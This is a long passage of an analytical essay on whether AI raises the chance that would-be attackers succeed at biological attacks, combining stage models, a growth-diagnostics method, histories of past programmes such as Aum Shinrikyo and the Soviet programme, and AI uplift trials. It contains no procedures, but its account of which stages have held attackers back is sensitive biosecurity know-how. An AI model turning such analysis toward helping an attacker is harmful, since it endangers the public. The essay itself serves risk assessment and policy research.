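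Persistence also affects every stage, since someone who keeps trying can fix one weakness after another. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so of those willing to work for a month, 16% would last six months and 8% a year. The median answers in Righetti's survey of experts imply that, among science graduates, those who would last at least six months account for 85% of the total chance of laboratory success. The chance is concentrated in the same way as in the invented example, though this estimate comes from expert judgement, not observation.

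Some people who seem to lack several of the things an attacker needs may lack only patience. On Righetti's assumption, if AI cut a year's work to three months, the share of people who would see it through would rise from 8% to 32%. AI could do this by saving a little time at every stage, even if it didn't help much with any one of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks that most disturbed individuals might not have the patience for a process lasting months, even with an AI system to guide them.

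People can also fill a gap by recruiting someone. If each of the ten could recruit one of the better-informed 990 to supply the knowledge, each would have a 30% chance of passing that stage without AI. Their expected number of successes would start at 1.9 instead of 0.13, and AI would only double it. AI therefore adds most for people who can't recruit, such as loners or groups afraid of informers.

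However, recruitment can also turn people with several gaps into a team with only one. Suppose one person is good only at laboratory work and another only at operations, and each has an 80% chance of success at their own stage and 2% at each of the other two. Alone, each has a 0.03% chance of overall success, which would rise to only about 1% if AI raised their chance at the knowledge stage to 60%. Working together under the best-shot rule, they have a 1.3% chance without AI and 38% with it. An analyst who assessed the two separately would conclude that AI added little to either person's chance of success.

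### Who decides to try

The 1,000 people in the example would attempt an attack with or without AI, but real people may be put off by a task that looks hopeless. Righetti observes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. In Righetti's scenario of a highly capable AI system, science graduates and people without such degrees therefore attempt attacks at twice the rate, while the rate for people with doctorates in laboratory biology stays the same.

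Suppose the people in the example attempt an attack only if their chance of success is at least 10%. Without AI nobody tries, but with AI the ten try, and 3.8 of them succeed on average. The ratio of successes with AI to successes without it is infinite, which is one more reason to report the absolute change beside it. Because the ten never tried without AI, the record of past attacks would be empty whether or not they existed, so an analyst can't use it to tell whether such people exist.

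People act on what they believe their chances are, and they may be wrong. Hong and colleagues found that over the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. If potential attackers are similar, AI's reputation may attract many people who have several gaps. Attempts would then rise much faster than successes. In the example, all 990 could make attempts and add only 1.2 expected successes to the 3.8 from the ten.

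The wish to attack may be correlated with ability, but experts disagree about the direction. Amodei thinks they "may even be negatively correlated", because a person with the skill to release a plague probably has a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that many terrorists are "at least relatively well-educated". Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely as science graduates to make an attempt in a given year, partly because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

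The covariance rule also applies when the chance of attempting an attack replaces one of the stages. If capable people are the least likely to try, multiplying average ability by average intent overstates today's danger, and AI that helps the unskilled could add a great deal to it. If capable people are more likely to try, today's danger is greater than the averages suggest, and the main concern is a trained person with only one gap left in their ability. The two views only partly conflict, since Amodei is mainly considering disturbed loners and Righetti is comparing levels of education. There are too few cases to settle the matter. Both start from the view that very few people of any kind want to carry out such an attack. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, likewise told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism.

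### What a study would have to record

To find people who lack only one thing, researchers would need to know how well each participant does at every stage without AI. They would also need to report which stages each person passed, because separate success rates for each stage can't distinguish the specialists from the second population.

Hong and colleagues recorded much of this. They scored each participant's earlier experience separately for each of five laboratory tasks, tested reasoning, and asked about previous use of AI. But they admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, which excluded almost anyone resembling the ten. They could look for differences in AI's effect between participants on only one task, because too few people succeeded at the harder ones. On that task, they found no sign that the benefit depended on reasoning, biology experience or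 experience with AI. This is weak evidence that AI helps everyone equally, since 84% of participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale.

Other studies have recorded less about each participant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes two groups of self-reported novices, 10 without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. Those in the larger group typically completed one task each, so researchers can't tell whether the people AI helped most would have done well or badly on other tasks.

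A study of this question would recruit people who are strong at most stages and weak at one. It could compare each person's results with and without AI on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, so that differences between people mattered less. Researchers would also have to ask participants about things that a laboratory trial doesn't test, such as how long they would persist, how much money they could spend and whether they could find a partner. Their answers would be less reliable than test results, but without them researchers couldn't distinguish a person who lacks only knowledge from one who lacks everything else too.

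Experts and teams are the obvious groups to search for attackers who lack only one capability, but they are harder to study than novices. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that they are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and such work needs stricter oversight. It recommends piloting these studies now. Even a very good study would identify only people with the right mix of abilities. Its participants would be volunteers who mean no harm, so evidence about intent would have to come from elsewhere.

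### The condition on which the argument depends

The example describes real attackers only if some people who intend harm lack nothing except what AI supplies. The next table varies the number of such people among the 1,000 and keeps the rest of the original example the same.

| People who lack only knowledge | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Ratio | Their share of the increase |
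|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 5.03 | 7.0 | 86% |
| 50 | 1.21 | 20.3 | 17 | 97% |

Two such people in a thousand would account for more than half of the increase. The worry is therefore hard to dismiss with a trial of ordinary novices, but the conclusion also depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. There is better evidence about people like the 990. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study, stresses the gap between describing a biological threat and producing one, especially for people without relevant expertise.

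The second fact is easy to overlook because the example starts with people who have already decided to attack. Suppose instead that 10,000 people lacked only knowledge, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack each year. Together they would make an average of one attempt a century. With AI's help, 38% of attempts would succeed, or about one every 260 years. If attempts were a hundred times more frequent, one would succeed every two or three years.

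Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about AI and biology is the gap between what AI makes possible and what bad actors choose to do. He replies in the same essay that the gap is flimsy protection, because motives change and a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". But the motive has to arise in someone who lacks only what AI can supply. If it arises in one of the 990, AI raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.06% to 0.12%.

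## Finding what limited past programmes and plots

Nobody has counted the people who lack only what AI can supply, but past programmes give some evidence about what attackers have lacked. Most of those programmes failed, but it is hard to tell which stage stopped them, because a failed group has usually done several things badly and nobody can rerun its programme with only one of them fixed. Economists have the same problem explaining why poor countries stay poor, and they have developed a method for it.

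### Signs of a binding constraint

A poor country may have corrupt officials, bad roads, few trained workers and expensive loans at once. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argue that its government should find the problem that most holds back growth and deal with it first. They split the benefit of slightly easing problem j into a direct gain, λⱼ, and the side effects on every other problem. They advise reformers to start where λⱼ looks largest, because the side effects can be harmful and are very hard to predict.

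The problem that looks worst may have a small λ. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do little for a country whose firms saw nothing worth investing in. In the product model of an attack, λ for a stage is P/pᵢ, which is largest at the weakest stage. In the strict weakest-link model, an actor who misses two thresholds has a λ of zero at both. So if help at one stage made no difference, that is poor evidence that the stage was no obstacle.

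One of three signs of a binding constraint is that relaxing it changes results. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, describes an economy short of capital, where extra money from abroad should set off an investment boom. If firms lacked good projects instead, people would spend the money on consumption. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that Ghana expanded schooling faster than Thailand after 1970, but Thai incomes boomed while Ghana's stagnated, so schooling was probably not what held Ghana back most.

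When a scarce input is the binding constraint, people also pay high prices for it, and those who can't get it find substitutes. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, lists interest rates and the wage gains from education among the prices to check, and treats firms financing themselves as a clue that borrowing is difficult.

The last sign of a binding constraint is that those who need the scarce thing least do best. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn quotes Hausmann's example that camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses don't, which suggests that water is the limit. Hahn adds that one set of constraints may limit existing firms while another stops new firms from appearing. The same could be true of attackers, and a record of past plots would include only the plots that got started.

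Weapons programmes have no market prices, so an analyst has to look at the money and time they spent and the risk of discovery they accepted. Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure they have found the right constraint. Using the method still requires people to state their assumptions. Anyone who says that AI help with laboratory work would be decisive is assuming that laboratory work is what limits somebody, and can be asked for evidence of that.

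### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, had earlier run the most extensive non-state biological programme yet uncovered. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* with the help of key insiders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on the first edition of their study and some early work for it.

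Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, though only about a dozen people in its inner circle carried out its crimes. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, puts the programme's cost at about $10 million over six years. Several times between 1990 and 1993, Aum released what it had made, but as far as anyone knows, the releases harmed nobody.

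Bleek thinks that Aum most likely failed at acquisition, but calls the overall failure "over determined". If the cult had got past acquisition, it would probably have struggled with laboratory work. If it had managed that too, it would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and its delivery was so crude that few others would have fallen ill. This judgement is better supported than most such counterfactuals, because Aum went on to the later stages even though it had probably failed at the first, so investigators could see how badly it did at all of them.

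The signs narrow down the binding constraint a little. The cult had plenty of money and it didn't help, so money was not the constraint. The cult's chemical programme, which had the same leader, funds and need for secrecy, did kill people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, at the study's launch, said a suitably trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel". Chemistry needs less tacit knowledge, so its better results suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge held back the biological programme. But different people ran the technical work, and the chemists may have been more competent.

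A single cause may also explain failures at several stages. Bleek attributes Aum's troubles as much to its bungling approach as to the inherent difficulty of the task. The cult's leaders had short attention spans and a taste for science fiction, and in 1990 they dismantled their facilities because they mistook unrelated arrests for a sign of a coming raid. Aum had at least three binding constraints if they are counted by stage, but perhaps only one or two if they are counted by cause. Hausmann and colleagues deal with the same ambiguity by first finding the part of the economy that is failing and then asking why.

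### Al-Qaeda and the 2001 letters

Al-Qaeda's effort was much smaller. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the organisation needed a scientist to take over its biological programme, and an ally in South-East Asia supplied a man with a biology degree. He spent several months of 2001 in a laboratory in Afghanistan. The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had obtained an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, reported a start-up budget of a few thousand dollars for chemical and biological work. The American invasion ended the project before it produced a usable weapon.

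Al-Qaeda looked outside its own ranks for a scientist, which suggests that laboratory work was the binding constraint at the time. But the project was also short of money and time, and it never reached delivery, so nobody knows whether al-Qaeda would have failed at that stage too.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them alone. The scientist died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the material came from. The attacks took weeks and cost very little. If the FBI is right, the attacker needed almost nothing else, because the job already provided training, materials and a place to work.

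Bleek counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters. Aum had millions of dollars, but its attempt harmed no one, while the letters, sent by one trained insider, killed five people. This contrast fits the camel test well, but it can't identify a single constraint, because the insider had skill, materials and premises together. An outsider with the same skill might have failed to acquire the materials. The letters do show that, for at least one kind of person, no technical stage was a serious obstacle, and perhaps only the wish to attack was missing.

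### State programmes

The Soviet programme was the largest. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book estimates that the programme cost $35 billion over some sixty years. Lynn Eden's introduction to a set of reviews of the book, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), cites a report that the programme made hundreds of tons of one agent, so no stage of development stopped it outright. Sources disagree on how far its more advanced work got. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* credits it with altered organisms and sophisticated delivery systems. Ouagrham-Gormley's book says that work on engineered organisms, the programme's main focus in its last two decades, never got beyond exploration.

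Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes an episode that comes close to an experiment. The Soviet authorities moved production of a finished weapon to a second site, which took five years. The staff there had samples and extensive written instructions but still could not make the weapon. They learned what they were missing only when a team from the original institute came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to their own site.

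Tacit knowledge was therefore the binding constraint, because supplying it changed the result, whereas the second site already had plenty of written information. Local adaptation became the next constraint. The Soviet leadership was also willing to relax secrecy to get round the shortage of tacit knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015) explains that the leadership normally kept scientists apart for secrecy, but let small groups help elsewhere when a task needed special knowledge.

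Organisational problems limited the American and Soviet programmes in different ways. In the Arms Control Association's account of the book, Soviet scientists falsified results to avoid punishment for slow progress, while American scientists exchanged ideas freely until their programme ended in 1969. But the American facilities often lacked people who could turn research into a weapon, whereas the Soviet ones had them. Eden stresses that the American programme was poorly coordinated and had low priority. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal. The Soviet Union spent roughly fifty times as much and produced a far larger one, but both programmes achieved less than their budgets might suggest.

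Iraq worked on biological weapons for about twenty years with around a hundred people, and spent over $80 million in the last five years alone. It built up large stocks, but its bombs would have been ineffective, which suggests that delivery limited the programme rather than acquisition or laboratory work. South Africa spent over $30 million in twelve years and produced only poisons for assassinations. Whether that counts as failure depends on how much more its sponsors wanted.

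In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the journal article that preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that intangible factors such as these constrain small programmes in the same way as large ones, and that covert programmes suffer more because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading. If so, secrecy makes laboratory work and delivery harder even for a group with people competent at both.

| Case | Money | People | Time | Outcome | What appears to have bound |
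|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About $10 million | About a dozen in the inner circle, with helpers | Six years | Several releases, no known casualties | Several: acquisition, laboratory work and delivery, perhaps with poor management behind them all |
| Al-Qaeda | A few thousand dollars to start | A few, including one biology graduate | Months of laboratory work | No usable weapon | Laboratory work first; later stages unknown |
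| 2001 letters | Very little | One, according to the FBI | Weeks | Five deaths, 17 others ill | No technical stage, if the FBI is right |
| Soviet Union | $35 billion | Thousands of scientists | About sixty years | Very large stocks; advanced work disputed | Several in turn: tacit knowledge, then local adaptation, with secrecy slowing both |
| Iraq | Over $80 million in the last five years | About 100 | Twenty years | Large stocks, ineffective bombs | Delivery |
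| South Africa | Over $30 million | A small covert staff | Twelve years | Poisons for assassination | Unclear, since its aims may have been limited |

Several constraints seem to have held back the two best-documented programmes, Aum's and the Soviet Union's, though that may be partly because they are so well documented. Fewer constraints seem to have limited al-Qaeda's and Iraq's projects, but a closer study might find more.

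States and terrorists also had different goals. An army wants weapons that are reliable, keep in storage and work on a battlefield. A programme can fail by that standard and still have enough skill to hurt people, so the states' poor returns on their money are only loosely relevant to someone who would settle for a much less capable weapon.

### What the counts add

Case studies examine very few actors in depth. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database covers many more, listing incidents in which groups or individuals outside any government sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These actors obtained a weapon in 263 of 581 recorded attempts (45%). They succeeded in 26 of the 130 attempts involving biological agents (20%), including 10 of the 48 made by individuals (21%).

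Of the 451 non-biological attempts, 237 (53%) succeeded, more than twice the rate for biological attempts. Aum's attempts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The pattern fits the idea that biological work requires something scarce, but the other categories include some very simple weapons, and a fair comparison would need attempts of similar ambition.

The figure for individuals is more surprising. If their 48 attempts are a subset of the 130, the other 82 produced 16 successes, or 20%, so groups did no better than people working alone. Groups should have had a clear advantage if the binding constraint were money or a lack of colleagues. Individuals may set themselves easier targets, or more often be insiders. The similar rates could also be due to chance, since 48 cases are compatible with a true rate for individuals anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

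Obtaining a weapon is also well short of a successful attack. The 26 had completed acquisition and any laboratory work their weapon required, but the count doesn't show how many could have delivered it or how much harm it could have done. An analyst who uses the 20% to set a parameter should apply it only to acquisition and laboratory work.

### Why failures go unrecorded

Investigators can work backwards from the victims of a successful attack, but a failed attack may leave them nothing to investigate. Aum sprayed material near the Japanese parliament and an airport, and the authorities didn't notice. When neighbours later complained about a smell, the police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If Aum had given up violence before that attack, the world might never have learned that it had a biological programme.

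Even after the arrests, the Japanese authorities took more interest in the chemical programme, because it had caused casualties. Bleek writes that key members had apparently never given a detailed account of the biological work until Danzig's team interviewed them. States can hide failures for longer. Western governments knew very little about the Soviet programme until a scientist defected in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association's review. Plots that end at the planning stage are the easiest to miss, since there may be nothing to find except a conversation or some notes.

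Missing failures make the recorded success rate too high. If the database recorded every success but only half of the failures, the true figure for biological agents would be 26 of 234, or 11%. The recorded rate could also be too low, because some of the 104 recorded failures may be people whom the police arrested while they still had other approaches to try. If that were true of 30 of them, excluding those cases would leave 26 successes in 100, or 26%. Any people who secretly obtained a weapon and never used it would raise the true rate further. Nobody knows the size of any of these errors. Missing failures probably matter most for planning, while arrests could interrupt any stage.

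### What so few cases can show

An actor's record contains no information about its chances at a stage it never reached. This is true of Al-Qaeda at delivery, and of every other plot that collapsed before then. Later stages therefore have fewer observations. If only three groups had ever reached delivery and all three had failed, the true probability of success at that stage could still be as high as 63%, because three groups with that chance would all fail about 5% of the time. And since the probability of success at delivery is conditional on success at the earlier stages, Aum's poor performance with material that probably didn't work is only an indirect guide to how a group with working material would do.

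Hahn's point about firms that never appear raises a further difficulty. If a lack of laboratory skill discourages nearly all unskilled people from trying, most people in the record will have some skill. Comparing them with one another will then make skill look less important than it is, because the people whom a lack of skill stopped completely are missing.

The rarity of attacks doesn't identify the constraint either. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty WMD attack within five or ten years. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No biological attack of that scale followed, but the reason may be a lack of motive as much as the difficulty of the stages, as with the many trained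 biologists who attack nobody.

The record is more useful for ruling out simple explanations. Aum shows that money and some scientific education are not enough, and the Soviet transfer shows that detailed instructions can be useless to people who lack practice. If the FBI is right, the anthrax letters show that one person in the right position can cause deaths. Sceptics take the first two cases as evidence that several constraints usually bind at once. The cases are good evidence about Aum and the Soviet Union, but Bleek warns that Aum was unusually strange and that future groups may be less inept.

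These cases are also all old. The most recent dates from 2001, and most of the programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied had ended by the early 1990s. Eden notes that researchers published a major advance in gene editing as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book was nearing completion, and asks whether its argument will still hold with such tools. The answer depends on where the work still requires tacit knowledge and how often the new methods go wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have predicted the end of the skill barrier with every new technology since the 1980s. That record is a reason to doubt the next such prediction. But Rodrik's studies of growth find that binding constraints change over time, and the Soviet staff who needed visiting experts to understand their instructions did not have AI systems to consult.

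## Measuring which stages AI helps with

Researchers can measure AI uplift on harmless versions of some of the work, though they can't rerun a past programme with an AI system added. Most trials cover planning or laboratory work, and very few test acquisition or delivery. The laboratory trials have asked participants to answer questions, write out a procedure, or work at a bench. AI's measured benefit is largest for answering questions, smaller for writing procedures, and smallest for bench work.

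### Planning an attack on paper

In one of the first such trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the think tank RAND had 36 people play attackers and write plans. Some used one of two chatbots as well as the internet. Scores were slightly lower with one chatbot and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' AI-assisted plans had flaws serious enough to make success extremely unlikely.

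This study is now mostly of historical interest because it tested chatbots from 2023. Participants used the public versions, which often refused their requests, so RAND measured the chatbots and their safeguards together. That measurement is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who uses a public chatbot, but not from one who has a model without safeguards.

OpenAI avoided the problem by giving its participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students gave written answers about how to create a biological threat. AI raised the average score in both groups, more so for the biologists, but the gains were below one point on a ten-point scale and not statistically significant. In a planning exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, novices with Claude did a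 little better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

### Answering questions and writing procedures

AI has a much larger effect on tests of knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that the novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Accuracy can quadruple only if it starts at 25% or lower, so the ratio partly reflects how poorly the novices without AI did. The AI models also scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which means the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

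Writing a complete laboratory procedure is closer to the real work. In Anthropic's trials of this kind, biologists with Claude scored 1.82 and 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives average scores from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model, a ratio of about 2.5. All these groups were small, so the difference between 1.82 and 1.97 is not meaningful, and the rise to 2.5 may be partly due to chance.

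| Trial | Participants | AI tested | Result against internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 experts, students and novices | Two public chatbots from 2023 | Slightly lower with one, slightly higher with the other | Not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | GPT-4, research version | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists, 0.25 for students | Not significant |
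| Anthropic, procedure writing, 2025 | Small groups of biologists | Claude Opus 4.5 for the higher figure | 1.82 and 1.97 times the score | Small samples |
| Anthropic, procedure writing, 2026 | Small groups of biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 2.5 times the score | Small samples |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Models available before February 2026 | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |

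These ratios compare scores, which can change by a different factor from the probability of completing a stage. In the 2026 trial, participants' procedures contained an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that a procedure works only if it has no critical failures, and that failures occur at random. About 0.14% of procedures would then work at an average of 6.6 failures, and about 1.4% at an average of 4.3. Reducing failures by about a third would make a flawless procedure about ten times as likely, though still very rare.

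Real failures are probably concentrated among the weaker participants, which would make flawless procedures more common in both groups. People at a bench can also notice when something has gone wrong and try again. A written test doesn't measure that or any of the hands-on work.

### The Active Site trial

The Active Site trial is the largest to have put novices in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but left them to find out how to do the work themselves. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked.

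Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous questions in the public versions. Both groups had taken a four-hour course in using language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together represent the central part of a longer laboratory workflow. Four people with AI and five people without it succeeded at all three.

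| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not quite significant) |
| Core task with a large design component | 12 of 77 (15.6%) | About 18% | About 0.85 |
| Typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| All three core tasks, estimated from all the data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |

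The trial was too small to reveal much about the main outcome. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the three tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Both forecasts were too high for both groups, so the result lowers the estimate of what novices can do with or without AI.

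AI did help with parts of the work. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also completed the easiest core task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI completed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

A stage model explains how people can do better at almost every step without doing better overall. Completing all three core tasks requires completing the hardest ones, and the AI group did slightly worse on one of these. Multiplying the observed ratios for the two tasks in the table, 1.25 and 0.85, gives 1.06, so most of the gain on the easy task disappears. In a product model, getting further through a task doesn't raise the estimated chance of success unless the person eventually finishes it. An attacker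 with more than eight weeks might finish, though, so the progress still has some value as evidence.

Multiplying single-task results can overstate how much AI helps with a whole sequence of tasks. In the estimates from all the data, AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, and cubing that figure for three tasks gives 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimate a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, and 2.9 is above the upper end of that estimate's range. AI helped with some tasks more than others, and the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If one general ability decided success at every task, the ratio for the whole sequence would equal the ratio for the hardest task.

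Even the main outcome only partly tests the laboratory stage. Participants completed the tasks separately, without having to use the product of one in the next, and the researchers simplified some of them. METR describes the result as no significant effect on "end-to-end success", but success here meant completing three separate exercises. The study did not test whether participants could combine the steps, and AI might help with that more or less than it did with the individual tasks.

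The only other similar published bench trial of novices is the 2025 pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. It had 10 participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with 10 people only a very large difference would have been.

### When the AI is wrong

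The obvious explanation for the contrast with the knowledge tests seemed to be that the AI gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to carry it out. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the tests to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well someone drives.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, checked this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) by going back to the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. They recounted the results of one core task, the one with the large design component, in which participants had to make some choices that needed only a computer before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who began the task as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several options at once, only some of them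 right, and then used the wrong ones. When the researchers counted what people used in their last attempt, they found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked.

| Step, AI group only | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 60 of 77 (78%) | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Made workable choices | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Succeeded at the hands-on work | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
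| Completed the whole task | 12 of 77 (16%) | 12 of 77 (16%) |

Each column is a small stage model, and the rates in both multiply to the same product. Hands-on work is clearly the binding constraint in the original count, but in the recount the choices made at a computer held people back almost as much. If everyone in the AI group who began had chosen correctly and then had the same 41% chance at the bench, 32% of the group would have completed the task, well above the roughly 18% of the internet group who did. If they had made the same poor choices but done the bench work perfectly, 38% of the AI group would have completed it.

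The 32% is probably too high. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. The recount also covers only one task, and the internet group would need a similar recount to show how much the AI's mistakes affected results compared with the mistakes people make without it. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about equally often, and that the models frequently gave wrong answers on this task.

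A language model can fail a novice because it lacks the answer, or because the question was too badly put to get an answer the model could have given. Both seem to have happened. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2025 models handled poor questions much worse than 2026 models do, and also made several serious mistakes that the newer models don't make.

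This changes what the trial implies about later models. A chatbot with more accurate advice would help novices little if their manual skill was the binding constraint. But if the constraint was bad advice, the next generation of chatbots may already have relaxed it. The recount suggests that both mattered on this task, though how far tacit knowledge holds people back remains in dispute. The 1.42 applies to novices using the models of mid-2025, so an assessor shouldn't assume it holds for novices using later ones.

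A bench trial with 2026 models would test this directly. Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work, and expect that they could find greater uplift. These trials take a long time to set up. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. METR proposes running a trial about every six months and testing several models together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

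### What developers say about their newest models

Developers' own tests are more recent, but most test the AI model alone rather than a person using it. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Results on other tests are less one-sided. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), one of the company's models scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for experts.

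Two newer tests come closer to daily laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) of Gamow Labs gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next, then marked each agent's decision against the scientists' own. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria, with ranges from the low thirties to the high forties.

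The marking scheme is harsh, because a good scientist might have decided differently. Reilly and colleagues also found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and that a one-sentence hint often showed they had the knowledge to choose better. A trained biologist can supply such a hint, but a novice usually can't. If this holds outside the test, current models help trained people with the laboratory stage more than a score for the model working alone suggests, and help novices less.

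In its recent system cards, Anthropic judges how much its models could help whole classes of attacker. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but did not think the model could replace rare experts, which the threshold for novel weapons requires. Later that month Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 (*System Card*, 2026), because the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that counted against Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's rating of High for GPT-6.2 also concerns help to novices.

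These judgements concern a different question from the Active Site result, though the two seem to conflict. The models judged are about a year newer, and a company deciding on safeguards has reason to assume the worst where its evidence is unclear. "Meaningfully help" could also describe a model that raises a novice's chance of success at the laboratory stage from 5% to 10%, or one that raises it from 5% to 50%.

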